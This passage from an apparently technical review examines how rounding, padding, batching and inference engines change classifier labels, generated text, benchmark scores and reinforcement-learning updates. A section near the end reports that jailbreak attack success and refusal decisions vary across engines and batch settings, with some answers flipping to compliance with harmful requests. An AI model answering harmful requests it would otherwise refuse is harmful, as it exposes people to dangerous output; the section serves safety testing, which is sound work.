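| fp32 to bf16 | 1.6% | 40.4% |
| fp32 on a GPU to 8-bit integers on a CPU | 1.5% | 38.6% |
| Batch size | 0.02% | 5.2% |
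| Position in the batch | none | none |
| Other texts in the batch, with the same shape | none | none |

The batch-size row combines several number formats. In fp32, changing only the batch shape changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons, and probabilities moved by less than $10^{-5}$. In bf16, the same kind of change shifted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points. That largest shift occurred in the group with the widest margins and did not change the label. A shift that large can leave the label unchanged only when there are more than two classes, because with two, the winning label always has at least 50% and so cannot lose more than 50 points.

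As the margin condition predicts, bf16 changed labels far more often near ties, in 30.6% of cases with a margin below 0.01 but only 0.18% of cases with a margin of 0.25 or more. For one set of GPT-2 classifiers, switching from fp32 to fp16 moved the logits by at most 0.064 and changed none of 192 labels, while switching to bf16 moved them by up to 0.564 and changed two. The largest bf16 shift was about nine times the largest fp16 shift, close to the eightfold difference expected from the formats' unit roundoffs.

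The most sensitive design was a GPT-2 classifier that calculates how probable the whole text is under each possible label. For a text of $L$ tokens, the score for label $y$ is a sum of $L$ terms:

$$S_y = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, y).$$

If a label's score is the sum of $L$ terms, one per token, and rounding changes each term by up to $\varepsilon$, the score can change by up to $L\varepsilon$ and the gap between two labels by up to $2L\varepsilon$. With 200 tokens and an error of up to 0.005 per token, the gap could change by up to 2. A classifier that takes its scores from a single position does not add up errors in this way.

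Kasa and colleagues tested the effect of text length by cutting 256 film reviews to between 32 and 256 tokens, keeping the padded width the same. When they compared outputs from batch sizes 1 and 32 in bf16, the largest logit difference rose from 0.41 for the shortest texts to 1.53 for the longest, and the number of changed labels rose from 2 to 7. In fp32, no labels changed at any length.

More classes also make label changes more likely, because the probability is split among more alternatives and margins tend to be narrower. Changing the batch in bf16 altered about 3% of labels on a two-class sentiment task and 6 to 8% on a five-class version, even though the five-class logits moved only about half as far.

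Among classifiers of comparable accuracy, switching between fp32 and bf16 changed 3.7% of the small models' predicted labels and 0.6% of the large models'. The large models' probabilities changed more, although these models were more confident on average.

The move from a GPU to a CPU changed both the hardware and the number format. When the researchers changed only the hardware, none of 128 labels changed for either BERT or GPT-2, so the 8-bit integers probably caused most of the effect.

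Converting values to 8-bit integers can also make one text's result depend on the content of the other texts in its batch. The software divides each value by a scale and rounds the result. If it calculates the scale from the largest value in the whole batch, an unusually large value in one text makes the rounding coarser for all of them. In batches of 256, replacing the other texts changed 14 of 384 labels from the most sensitive GPT-2 design. When the scale was fixed in advance, the logits were bitwise identical after the other texts were replaced. The ordinary floating-point kernels in these tests did not have this problem.

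### Why padding changed more labels than rounding

Padding changed more labels than any other factor. It changed 35,591 of 176,778 labels in the GPT-2 classifiers and none in the same number of comparisons with the BERT classifiers. The changes come from the structural difference described earlier, which arises when a model with learned position vectors has padding on the left and numbers positions by column.

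Left padding alone was not the cause. Two further models, Qwen3 and ModernBERT, changed none of 29,463 labels, although Qwen3, a language model, also had padding on the left. ModernBERT had padding on the right. Both models use rotary positions, which affect attention only through the distance between tokens.

Kasa and colleagues then trained GPT-2 classifiers that numbered only the real tokens. Changing the width changed none of the 25,986 labels. When they switched the same models to column numbering, 5,769 labels changed, so the test could still detect the effect.

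The numbering has to be the same in training and at inference. The researchers fine-tuned 15 pretrained GPT-2 models with column numbering. Switching these models to real-token numbering only at inference reduced the changes to one in 29,463. But five of the models then gave every input the same label, so their agreement was not evidence that the correction worked.

A wide margin offers less protection against padding than against rounding. Among predictions with a margin of at least 4, padding changed 363 of about 121,000 labels. Changing the number format or moving from GPU to CPU changed none in 3.65 million comparisons at such margins. The margin condition applies to padding too, but $d$ can be very large. Even where the label stayed the same, the measured score change under padding was about 5 in the small GPT-2 models and 21 in the large ones.

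### How average accuracy hides label changes

Suppose that two backends label the same $N$ inputs. Of these, $a$ go from right to wrong, $b$ go from wrong to right, and $c$ go from one wrong label to another. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{b-a}{N}, \qquad \text{share of labels changed} = \frac{a+b+c}{N}.$$

With 10,000 inputs, $a = 50$, $b = 48$ and $c = 30$, accuracy falls by only 0.02 percentage points, although 1.28% of the labels change. When rounding causes the changes, gains and losses tend to cancel because rounding does not generally favour the correct label.

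In *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this in LLaDA, a language model that fills in masked text over several steps. On WinoGrande, a test in which each question has two possible answers, accuracy was the same to four decimal places on different GPUs, but 0.63% of the answers differed. Each changed answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so there must have been equal numbers of each.

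On PIQA, another two-choice test, Fang and colleagues compared 8-bit integers, bf16 and fp16. The standard deviation of the accuracy was 0.06 percentage points, while pairs of formats disagreed on an average of 0.94% of answers.

A change from one wrong answer to another does not affect accuracy. For example, one multiple-choice question describes a tall, intelligent boy with a scar and asks which trait he most likely inherited. The correct answer is height, but LLaDA's answer was the scar with 8-bit integers and intelligence in both 16-bit formats.

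A model can have the same accuracy on a test set with two backends and still give a particular person a different decision on each. A team that wants to know whether a new backend preserves a model's decisions therefore has to compare them input by input. Equal accuracy may be enough for a benchmark, since it shows that the new backend hasn't made the model worse on that test set.

### Thresholds, rankings and filters

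Many systems use a classifier's score, either with the label or instead of it. A moderation system might remove a post if its probability of being abusive is above 0.8, and a search engine might rank documents by their scores. A numerical difference can change these decisions even when the label stays the same.

Suppose a classifier with two classes gives probabilities of 0.801 and 0.199, and the system takes a different action if the first probability is below 0.8. The gap between the probabilities is 0.602, so the label can't change as long as neither moves by as much as 0.301. But if the first probability falls by just 0.002, the action changes. A decision based on a threshold is certain to stay the same only if the shift is smaller than the distance between the score and the threshold.

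If each score in a ranking can move by up to $d$, two items are guaranteed to keep their order when their scores are more than $2d$ apart. Neighbours in a long list often have much closer scores, even when the classifier is confident about each item's label.

Kasa and colleagues set several decision rules using the outputs of a reference system and then applied the same rules in other serving contexts. The table shows how often the decisions changed.

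| What changed | Action based on a threshold | Decision to abstain | Items in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 18.5% | 9.2% | 32.0% |
| fp32 to bf16 | 3.1% | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| Batch size, 32 to 8 | 0.0004% | none | 0.0042% |

The abstention rule was meant to leave the least certain 10% of texts unanswered. The last column gives the share of the highest-scoring 1% of items that were replaced by others. Switching to bf16 replaced about one in eight of these items, although it changed only 1.6% of labels on average. Changing the batch size altered no labels in 799,620 comparisons but affected a few thresholds and rankings. The experiments weighted combinations of models and settings equally, so the rates do not predict how often decisions would change in ordinary traffic.

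A team that monitors only labels would miss most of these effects. It would also need a separate test for each use of the score. For example, recomputing the predictions that have a small margin can catch changed labels but may miss a confident prediction whose score is close to a threshold.

### Medical models on several GPUs

Medical models often run on one machine during evaluation and on several GPUs in deployment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two setups in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*. They first ran HuatuoGPT2-7B, a medical language model, on ordinary medical questions, using a standard setup on one device and then DeepSpeed, a framework for running large models, on two GPUs.

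| Questions | Outputs that differed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US subset | 3,571 of 14,369 | 24.85% |
| MedQA, Chinese subset | 8,838 of 34,253 | 25.80% |
| webMedQA | 7,517 of 16,407 | 45.82% |

The weights, prompts and decoding settings were the same. These rates are much higher than those for most text classifiers, but they are not directly comparable, because a language model's output can diverge at every token, whereas a classifier makes only one decision. The test also changed the framework and the number of GPUs together, and it did not establish how much of the disagreement came from rounding or which outputs were medically correct.

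For image models, Wang and colleagues instead searched for small changes to an image, of at most 0.03 per pixel value, that left the single-device answer correct but made the multi-GPU answer wrong. ResNet-18 and RCLIP classified radiology images from the ROCO collection. The other three models answered questions about radiology images from the VQA-RAD dataset. The table gives the share of images for which the search succeeded on two GPUs, with four frameworks.

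| Model | DeepSpeed | FSDP | vLLM | TensorRT-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 27% | 22% | not supported | not supported |
| RCLIP | 41% | 38% | not supported | not supported |
| BLIP2-OPT-2.7B | 51% | 47% | 98% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33% | 42% | 93% | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33% | 65% | 81% | 81% |

Results on four GPUs were similar, with an overall range of 21% to 97%. The search altered each image to make the two systems disagree, so these figures show that a small change to a real image is often enough to produce a disagreement. They are not the rate at which ordinary, unaltered scans get different answers, which the study does not report.

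The researchers then looked for layers where the difference between the two systems suddenly increased, and found mainly normalizations and the operators that compute rotary positions. Running only those layers in higher precision reduced the average success rate on two GPUs from 56% to 21%, and the rate for ResNet-18 to zero.

For Qwen2.5-VL on vLLM, however, the rate fell only from 93% to 86%. The remaining disagreement could come from a structural difference between the two systems, which higher precision would not remove. It could also come from rounding elsewhere in the network, most of which still ran in its original precision.

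### Framework conversions and the 100% disagreement

Some reported label changes are far too large for rounding. Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues (2023), in *DeltaNN*, converted three image classifiers between four frameworks: Keras, PyTorch, TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite (TFLite), a version for mobile devices. They then compared each converted model with its original on 5,500 images. Of 36 conversions, 11 failed outright and 15 produced models that gave different labels for some images. In 11 of those 15, more than 35% of the labels differed. The largest difference was 100%, for the classifier ResNet101 converted from TFLite to Keras. (Another version of the paper gives a maximum of 72%.)

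Rounding could change every label only if every image, including those the model classified with high confidence, had a margin of at most twice the largest rounding difference. The TFLite version of ResNet101 classified 77% of the images correctly. A converted model that disagreed with it on every image would get that 77% wrong, so its accuracy could be no higher than about 23%.

In the same study, Louloudakis and colleagues also ran unconverted models on four kinds of GPU and at three levels of compiler optimization, which is a better test of rounding. The highest level allowed the compiler to break the IEEE rules for floating-point arithmetic. Changing the GPU or the optimization level never changed a label. This agrees with the survey by Schlögl and colleagues, in which hardware often changed the scores but rarely changed the labels.

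Louloudakis and colleagues looked for the cause of the conversion errors in one of the milder cases, where converting the classifier InceptionV3 from TensorFlow to TFLite had changed 4% of the labels. They compared the two models layer by layer and found that the weights differed by 0.0003 on average and by up to 0.011. When they put the original weights back into the converted model, all the disagreement disappeared. They traced the altered weights to TFLiteConverter, TFLite's conversion tool.

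The paper suggests that floating-point rounding may have altered the weights, but ordinary fp32 rounding is too small to explain the errors. It changes a number by at most about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ of its size, so an error of 0.011 would require a weight of more than 180,000. Rounding to a narrower format could produce errors of this size. However, copying a weight from one fp32 model to another requires no rounding, so the converter had a fault even though each change was small.

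This analysis covers only the 4% case, not the 100% disagreement. A follow-up, *FetaFix* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023), considered a wider range of causes, including image preprocessing, input sizes, the layout of data in memory and the model's graph of operators, as well as its weights. Its automatic repairs fixed 462 of 755 conversion faults and corrected or greatly improved 14 of 15 faulty conversions.

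## How one changed token alters a whole generated answer

Each token a language model generates becomes part of its input for the next, so if a numerical difference changes which of two almost equally likely tokens it generates, the rest of the answer can change too.

### Each token becomes input

Under greedy decoding, a model that has received the prompt $x$ chooses token number $t$ as

$$y_t = \arg\max_v\, z_t(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

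where $z_t(v)$ is the logit of the candidate token $v$. While two backends choose the same tokens, they have the same input and their logits differ only by rounding. After the first different choice, their inputs differ too, and even exact arithmetic would usually give two different texts. Cooper and colleagues therefore record only the position of the first difference between the texts from GPUs A and B,

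$$d = \min\{t : y^A_t \ne y^B_t\},$$

and treat everything after it as a comparison of two separate answers.

Rounding errors do not seem to build up from token to token before the outputs diverge. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compared the cached keys and values (the stored vectors through which attention reads earlier tokens) of batched bf16 requests with those of a batch-invariant reference. The distance between the two caches stayed flat until the first different token. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, it then jumped by a factor of 41 for the keys and 44 for the values.

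The replacement token usually ranks close to the original. In four of the five models that Chu and colleagues tested, it was always among the top three candidates. In the fifth, a reasoning model, about 10% of the replacements ranked below 50th, which a near-tie cannot explain.

Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama in bf16 and fp16 on 100 problems from GSM8K, a test of school-level arithmetic word problems, and 59 of the answers differed between the two formats. At the step where the two texts diverged, the median margin was about $10^{-5}$, and in 30 of the 59 cases the top two bf16 logits were exactly equal. In a comparison group of answers that agreed, the median margin was about 5.9.

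### How small chances add up

Suppose that each token has the same small chance $q$ of differing between two backends, as long as all earlier tokens agree. The chance that an answer of $T$ tokens differs somewhere is then

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^T \approx 1 - e^{-qT}.$$

Chu and colleagues measured $q$ between 0.3% and 1.3% when they changed the batch size in bf16. The last two rows of the table use their rates for Llama-3.1-8B and for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems.

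| Chance per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.48% | 38% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 1.16% | 69% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each token has a 0.48% chance of differing between two implementations, half of all answers will have diverged by token 144, or by token 60 if the chance is 1.16%. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers will almost certainly produce a different text, even though each token has only about a 1% chance of changing.

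In practice, the chance of a split varies from token to token. If $q_t$ is the chance at token $t$, the chance that the answer splits at some point is $1 - \prod_t (1-q_t)$. Most of the $q_t$ are close to zero because the margin is wide. Two answers of equal length can therefore have very different chances of splitting.

A more precise number format makes each token less likely to change. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that changing the batch disturbed the results 8.00 times as much in bf16 as in fp16, and 8,192 times as much in fp16 as in fp32, which are the ratios of the formats' unit roundoffs. They also tested directly whether margins matter by training models to keep wider ones. Token changes fell by 35%, and the share of GSM8K answers that split fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 points, with larger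 drops for wider target margins.

### Which probabilities move

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities behind these token choices. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters in bf16 on NVIDIA's A100, RTX A6000 and H200 GPUs and on Huawei's Ascend 910. Each test question shared a batch with up to 15 others. They repeated each configuration 50 times and compared the ten most likely tokens at every step, stopping as soon as any run produced a different token.

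About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5 points. The first figure is somewhat misleading because most of the ten candidate tokens have a probability near 0, and probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly varied. Those between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably. The pattern and size of the variation were similar across all four chips, all four models, and versions of one model from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

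The logits varied by similar amounts at every probability, so the difference comes from softmax. As with attention weights, a small change in the logits has little effect when one token has nearly all the probability. Fu and colleagues conclude that models differ in stability mainly because some more often split probability among several tokens or write longer answers, rather than because their arithmetic is noisier. They suggest that the token probabilities from a single run could show how susceptible a model is to these variations.

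These shifts also matter when a model samples tokens at random. A sampler can assign each token a range between 0 and 1 as wide as its probability, then draw a random number and take the token whose range contains it. If the first token's probability is 60.0% on one backend and 60.3% on another, the same random seed gives a different token in 0.3% of draws. A fixed seed therefore does not guarantee the same text on two backends.

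### A thousand answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times under greedy decoding, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. With batch-invariant kernels, all thousand answers were identical.

All the ordinary answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at token 103, after stating that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. There, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". This split explains very little of the variety, because the 992 answers must have diverged from one another later. Seven successive near-ties, each with two possible outcomes, can produce up to 128 different texts.

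Both birthplaces are correct, because Queens is part of New York City. Many token changes are similarly harmless. Two models wrote programs for HumanEval, a programming test, in both bf16 and fp16, and Du and colleagues ran the programs. For Qwen2.5-3B, only 26.2% of the texts were identical across the two formats, but 97.6% of the programs had the same result, pass or fail. The model solves about half of the problems, so constant failure doesn't explain this agreement.

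Longer reasoning gives a different path more chances to end in a different answer. On GSM8K, changing the format switched 19% of the same model's answers between right and wrong.

### Accuracy across twelve hardware settings

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such changes affect benchmark scores. They tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Each model ran under greedy decoding in 12 settings, which combined two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). Reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others up to 2,048.

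The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. AIME'24 consists of 30 problems from a mathematics competition for US school students.

| Test and measure | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24, problems with differing texts | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| AIME'24, average first different token | 46 | 430 | none |
| AIME'24, standard deviation of length (tokens) | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
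| AIME'24, standard deviation of accuracy (points) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| MATH500, problems with differing texts | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| MATH500, average first different token | 65 | 395 | 1,826 |
| MATH500, standard deviation of length (tokens) | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| MATH500, standard deviation of accuracy (points) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |

In fp16, answers first diverged six to nine times later than in bf16, close to the eightfold difference in unit roundoff. Accuracy on MATH500 was no steadier, because most answers were still long enough to diverge, and only fp32 made divergence rare.

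Chance probably contributed to the standard deviation of 9.15 points, since there were only 12 settings. With 30 problems, one answer is worth 3.3 points, so the standard deviation is less than three answers. If every problem were an independent coin toss between right and wrong, the expected standard deviation would be 9.13 points, so the measured value is as high as independent changes could normally produce. The three runs on four L40S GPUs had a standard deviation of 13.47 points, compared with 3 to 6 points in each of the other three hardware groups. The second reasoning model had a standard deviation of 4.60 points in bf16 and 6.00 in fp16, although bf16 was expected to vary more.

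On MATH500, where one answer is worth 0.2 points, the standard deviation in bf16 was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for all four models. This range is a better guide to the usual effect on a test of several hundred questions, and it is still larger than many of the improvements papers report.

Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling and concluded that low precision adds variation there too, but the evidence for this is weaker. They averaged the reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24 over 64 samples per problem. Across six settings, the standard deviation was 0.37 points in bf16 and 0.74 in fp32. Greedy accuracy in fp32 had not varied, so most of the fp32 variation presumably came from the random draws. With 30 problems and 64 samples each, random draws alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points, more than either measured value.

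### The same model on six engines

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, changed the software instead of the hardware. They ran five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on five inference engines, which are programs that load a language model and generate text. They used Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. All runs used an H100, fp16, greedy decoding and a batch size of one, and they prepared the prompts outside the engines so that each engine received the same input.

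The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for the two models with the largest gaps.

| Engine | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| transformers (reference) | 78.47% | 84.23% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | 84.15% |
| SGLang | 78.24% | 84.23% |
| vLLM | 78.32% | 83.85% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 84.53% |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 74.30% |

The largest score gap was 16.6 points, between transformers and Ollama. Individual answers changed more often than the score gaps alone would indicate. For the DeepSeek model, Ollama and transformers gave different final answers to 27.4% of the questions.

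### How much of the gap is rounding

Pape and colleagues traced much of the largest gaps to settings that the engines apply by default. These settings cause structural differences.

Ollama added an extra beginning-of-text marker to the prompt, even in the mode meant to pass prompts through unchanged. Removing it raised accuracy on GSM8K by 7.35 points for the DeepSeek model and 8.34 points for Llama. LMDeploy also added a marker for the DeepSeek model. Removing it raised accuracy from 73.54% to 78.24%, level with llama.cpp and SGLang.

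Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared in the text. The penalty usually divides a positive logit by 1.1, so a logit of 20 falls to about 18.2, a far larger change than rounding normally causes. The penalty is also poorly suited to arithmetic, because the model has to repeat numbers. Turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 11.67 points.

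The researchers tested the two Ollama corrections separately. For the DeepSeek model, their gains add up to 19 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, although applying both together could gain less. Once LMDeploy's marker is removed, the reference and the four engines other than Ollama are within 0.23 points of one another. The defaults can therefore explain nearly all of the gap for this model and test.

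Rounding had a larger effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, than on GSM8K. Pape and colleagues switched off optimizations that change the order of additions, such as prefix caching, which reuses stored results for the beginning of a prompt. They also changed how LMDeploy breaks exact ties between tokens. PyTorch picks the one with the lowest number, whereas LMDeploy's choice depended on which parallel thread finished first. The largest change from any one step was 3.54 points on GPQA, or seven questions, and 1.06 points on GSM8K.

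In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) compared five frameworks by running three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They report that about 39% of the score variance under default settings remained under greedy decoding. This figure also includes differences in prompt templates and in how the frameworks tokenize text, so it is not an estimate of the effect of rounding.

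Masoudian and colleagues found that under greedy decoding, vLLM matched the reference library almost exactly for the Llama and Gemma models, but Qwen's scores differed by an average of 2.5 points. They attribute this to vLLM's kernels. However, they list Qwen's default repetition penalty as 1.1 in the reference library and 1.0 in vLLM, while the other two models have 1.0 in both. The settings they list for greedy decoding do not include this penalty, so the different defaults, rather than rounding, may well have caused the difference in Qwen's scores.

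### Bias or noise

A wrong default can consistently lower a model's accuracy. In the tests by Pape and colleagues, removing the extra markers or the repetition penalty raised accuracy in nine of twelve comparisons and left it unchanged in the other three.

The numerical changes did not consistently raise or lower accuracy. Of the 42 comparisons in which the researchers switched off an optimization or changed the tie-breaking, 17 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and nine left it unchanged. The average change was about −0.02 points. No engine was consistently best, either. The transformers library had the best average rank but had the best score outright in only seven of 20 combinations of model and test.

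One would expect this if rounding determines which of several almost equally likely texts the model generates. Each greedy run then resembles a single random draw from those texts. The backend can change which text is drawn, but if the model solves a problem in 70% of them, the chance of a correct answer is roughly 70% on any backend. This argument applies to correct kernels with small errors. Large errors could push a model towards worse tokens, and a fault could do so consistently.

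### Comparing benchmark scores

If rounding adds noise without bias, its effect on a score depends on the number of questions. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of $N$ answers changes between right and wrong when the backend changes, and that each change is independent and equally likely to go either way. The accuracy difference between the two backends then has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{N}}.$$

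With $f = 0.19$, the rate Du and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-3B, this gives 8.0 points for 30 questions, 3.1 points for 198 and 1.2 points for the 1,319 questions in GSM8K. The choice of backend alone could produce a one-point lead on any of these tests.

Repeating a run on one backend may not reveal this uncertainty. Pape and colleagues ran every configuration with 12 random seeds, and most engines gave the same greedy accuracy on GPQA every time. Their error bars were therefore zero, even though accuracy differed by several points between engines. Running two models on the same engine removes some unfair differences in settings, but each model still gives only one answer per question. Averaging over several random samples or several backends gives a better estimate. Yuan and colleagues recommend multiple samples with error bars, or fp32 if there is only one greedy run.

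Changing the engine usually doesn't change how models rank when their scores are far apart. The order of the five models matched the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and test. The exception was on GPQA, where Qwen3 4B beat the DeepSeek model by 35.86% to 33.33% with transformers but lost by one question, 35.35% to 35.86%, with LMDeploy.

Readers of a paper often cannot tell which engine produced its scores. Pape and colleagues used a language model to find 9,018 machine learning papers from 2023 to 2025 that ran open-weight models. Of the 2,257 that provided no code, only 36% named the engine. The researchers recommend reporting the engine and its version, the number format, the hardware, the prompt handling, the decoding settings, and the score for each question.

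### Refusals and jailbreaks

A safety test often ends in a yes-or-no judgment of whether the model refused a harmful request. The first few tokens can decide the outcome, because an answer that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

Pape and colleagues used JailbreakBench, a set of prompts for testing whether a model can be tricked into answering harmful requests. The attack success rate for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by 8.9 points between engines, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted consistently. This shows that a result from one engine may not hold on another. The study did not trace the cause, and hidden defaults strongly affected the same DeepSeek model on GSM8K, so the 8.9-point difference cannot be attributed to rounding.

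Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, isolated the effect of batching more closely. In a first study of three small models, changing the batch altered 0.51% of the safety labels but only 0.14% of the labels on ordinary questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and found real changes in behaviour in only 17. In the rest, the automatic scoring had counted a rephrased refusal as a different decision. This correction, which relies on a single reviewer, lowers the rate to about 0.16%.

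A larger study of 15 models also did not reproduce the greater sensitivity of safety prompts. Safety and ordinary labels changed at nearly the same rate, and the rate for safety labels ranged from zero to 2.39%, depending on the model. In that study, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. In another study, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe answers. Batching therefore does not consistently make models safer or less safe, although it may do so for a particular model and setup.

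To check the mechanism, Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had changed before. Of these, 22 labels changed again with vLLM's standard kernels, but no labels or generated text changed with batch-invariant kernels.

A rate of 0.16% hardly affects an overall safety score, but it would mean 1,600 changed decisions in a million prompts like those in the test. Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the engine, kernels and batch settings that users will get, and including ordinary questions as a control. A simple first check is to count how many texts of any kind change with the batch size. Across the 15 models, this count had a correlation of 0.91 with the rate of changed safety labels, but the type of safety training did not detectably predict that rate.

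## Reinforcement learning when the sampling and training software disagree

In reinforcement learning, a numerical difference can change a model's weights as well as its answers, whereas in a deployed model whose training is finished it can change only the answers. This is because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers. The model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, for example with 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, and an update to the weights makes the tokens of successful answers more probable.

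Developers usually split reinforcement learning between two programs. The sampler, an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang, generates answers quickly. The trainer, a training engine such as Megatron or FSDP, computes the probability of every token in those answers and updates the weights. The system then copies the new weights to the sampler for the next round.

The sampling and training programs load the same weights but use different kernels. Even if they shared kernels, the matrix shapes and often the reduction orders would differ, because the sampler produces one token at a time while the trainer processes a whole answer at once. The two programs therefore assign different probabilities to the same token. Researchers call this the training-inference mismatch.

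### Where the ratio belongs

Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the trainer's probability of the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, $\mu(y \mid x)$ the sampler's probability, and $R$ the reward. The usual goal is to maximize the average reward of answers drawn from $\pi$. The gradient of that average is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

The answers, however, come from $\mu$. The standard correction is importance sampling, which Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, write as a weight on each answer:

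$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\,R\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

If an answer is twice as probable in the sampler as in the trainer, it counts half. Without the ratio, the estimate is biased.

Suppose only two tokens, A and B, are possible at some position. The trainer gives each 50%, while the sampler gives A 51% and B 49%. Both tokens lead to a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The derivative of the trainer's $\log \pi$ with respect to A's logit is 0.5 if the sampler picked A and −0.5 if it picked B.

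- Without the ratio, the average update is 0.51 × 0.5 − 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.01, which makes A more probable.
- With the ratio, the two terms have weights of 0.50/0.51 and 0.50/0.49, and the average is 0.

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this spurious part of the update "drift". When rewards are positive, drift moves the trainer's probabilities towards the sampler's. This would be harmless if the sampler were fixed, because the drift would stop once the probabilities matched. But the sampler receives the new weights after each update. If its kernels add a percentage point to A each time, the probabilities never match, and A becomes more probable with each update.

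Many methods subtract the average reward of several answers to the same prompt, which reduces drift but does not remove it. After an answer has a promising beginning, its expected reward is above the average for the prompt, so the update still has a drift term at that position.

### Small gaps over a long answer

The ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its $T$ tokens:

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

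If the trainer's probability is 0.1% higher for every token, the ratio is $1.001^{1000} \approx 2.72$ after 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 after 10,000. If the gaps had random signs instead, the ratio after 1,000 tokens would typically be only about 3% away from 1. A one-sided gap can occur for a particular answer but not for every answer, because the ratio averages exactly 1 over all the answers the sampler might give.

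Because the product can become so large, a few answers can dominate an update. Many methods therefore weight each token by its own ratio. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show that this approximates the correct weighting when the gaps are small. With $r_t = 1 + \delta_t$,

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t.$$

For the one-sided gap of 0.1%, the approximation gives 1.1 instead of 1.105 after 100 tokens, but 2 instead of 2.72 after 1,000.

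Leaving out the ratio also does more damage in longer answers. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to $T^2$, where $T$ is the length of the answer, so tripling the length makes the bound nine times as large. A longer answer has more tokens to contribute errors, and the text before each token is less representative of what the trainer would have produced.

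### How large the gaps are

In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with SGLang and recomputed the probabilities of about 20 million tokens with Megatron. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, the average of $\log(\mu/\pi)$ over the sampler's tokens, was 0.00064 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.0015 for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

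For small gaps, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the log ratio, so 0.00064 corresponds to a typical gap of about 3.6% per token. Even if such gaps were independent, the ratio for a 1,000-token answer would often be off by a factor of three.

The gaps are very uneven, though. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), the ratio differed from 1 by more than 0.05 for 11.5% of tokens when vLLM sampled in bf16 and another library computed the probabilities in fp32. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain part of the unevenness with an exact formula. If $p$ is the trainer's probability of the token and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, then

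$$r = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

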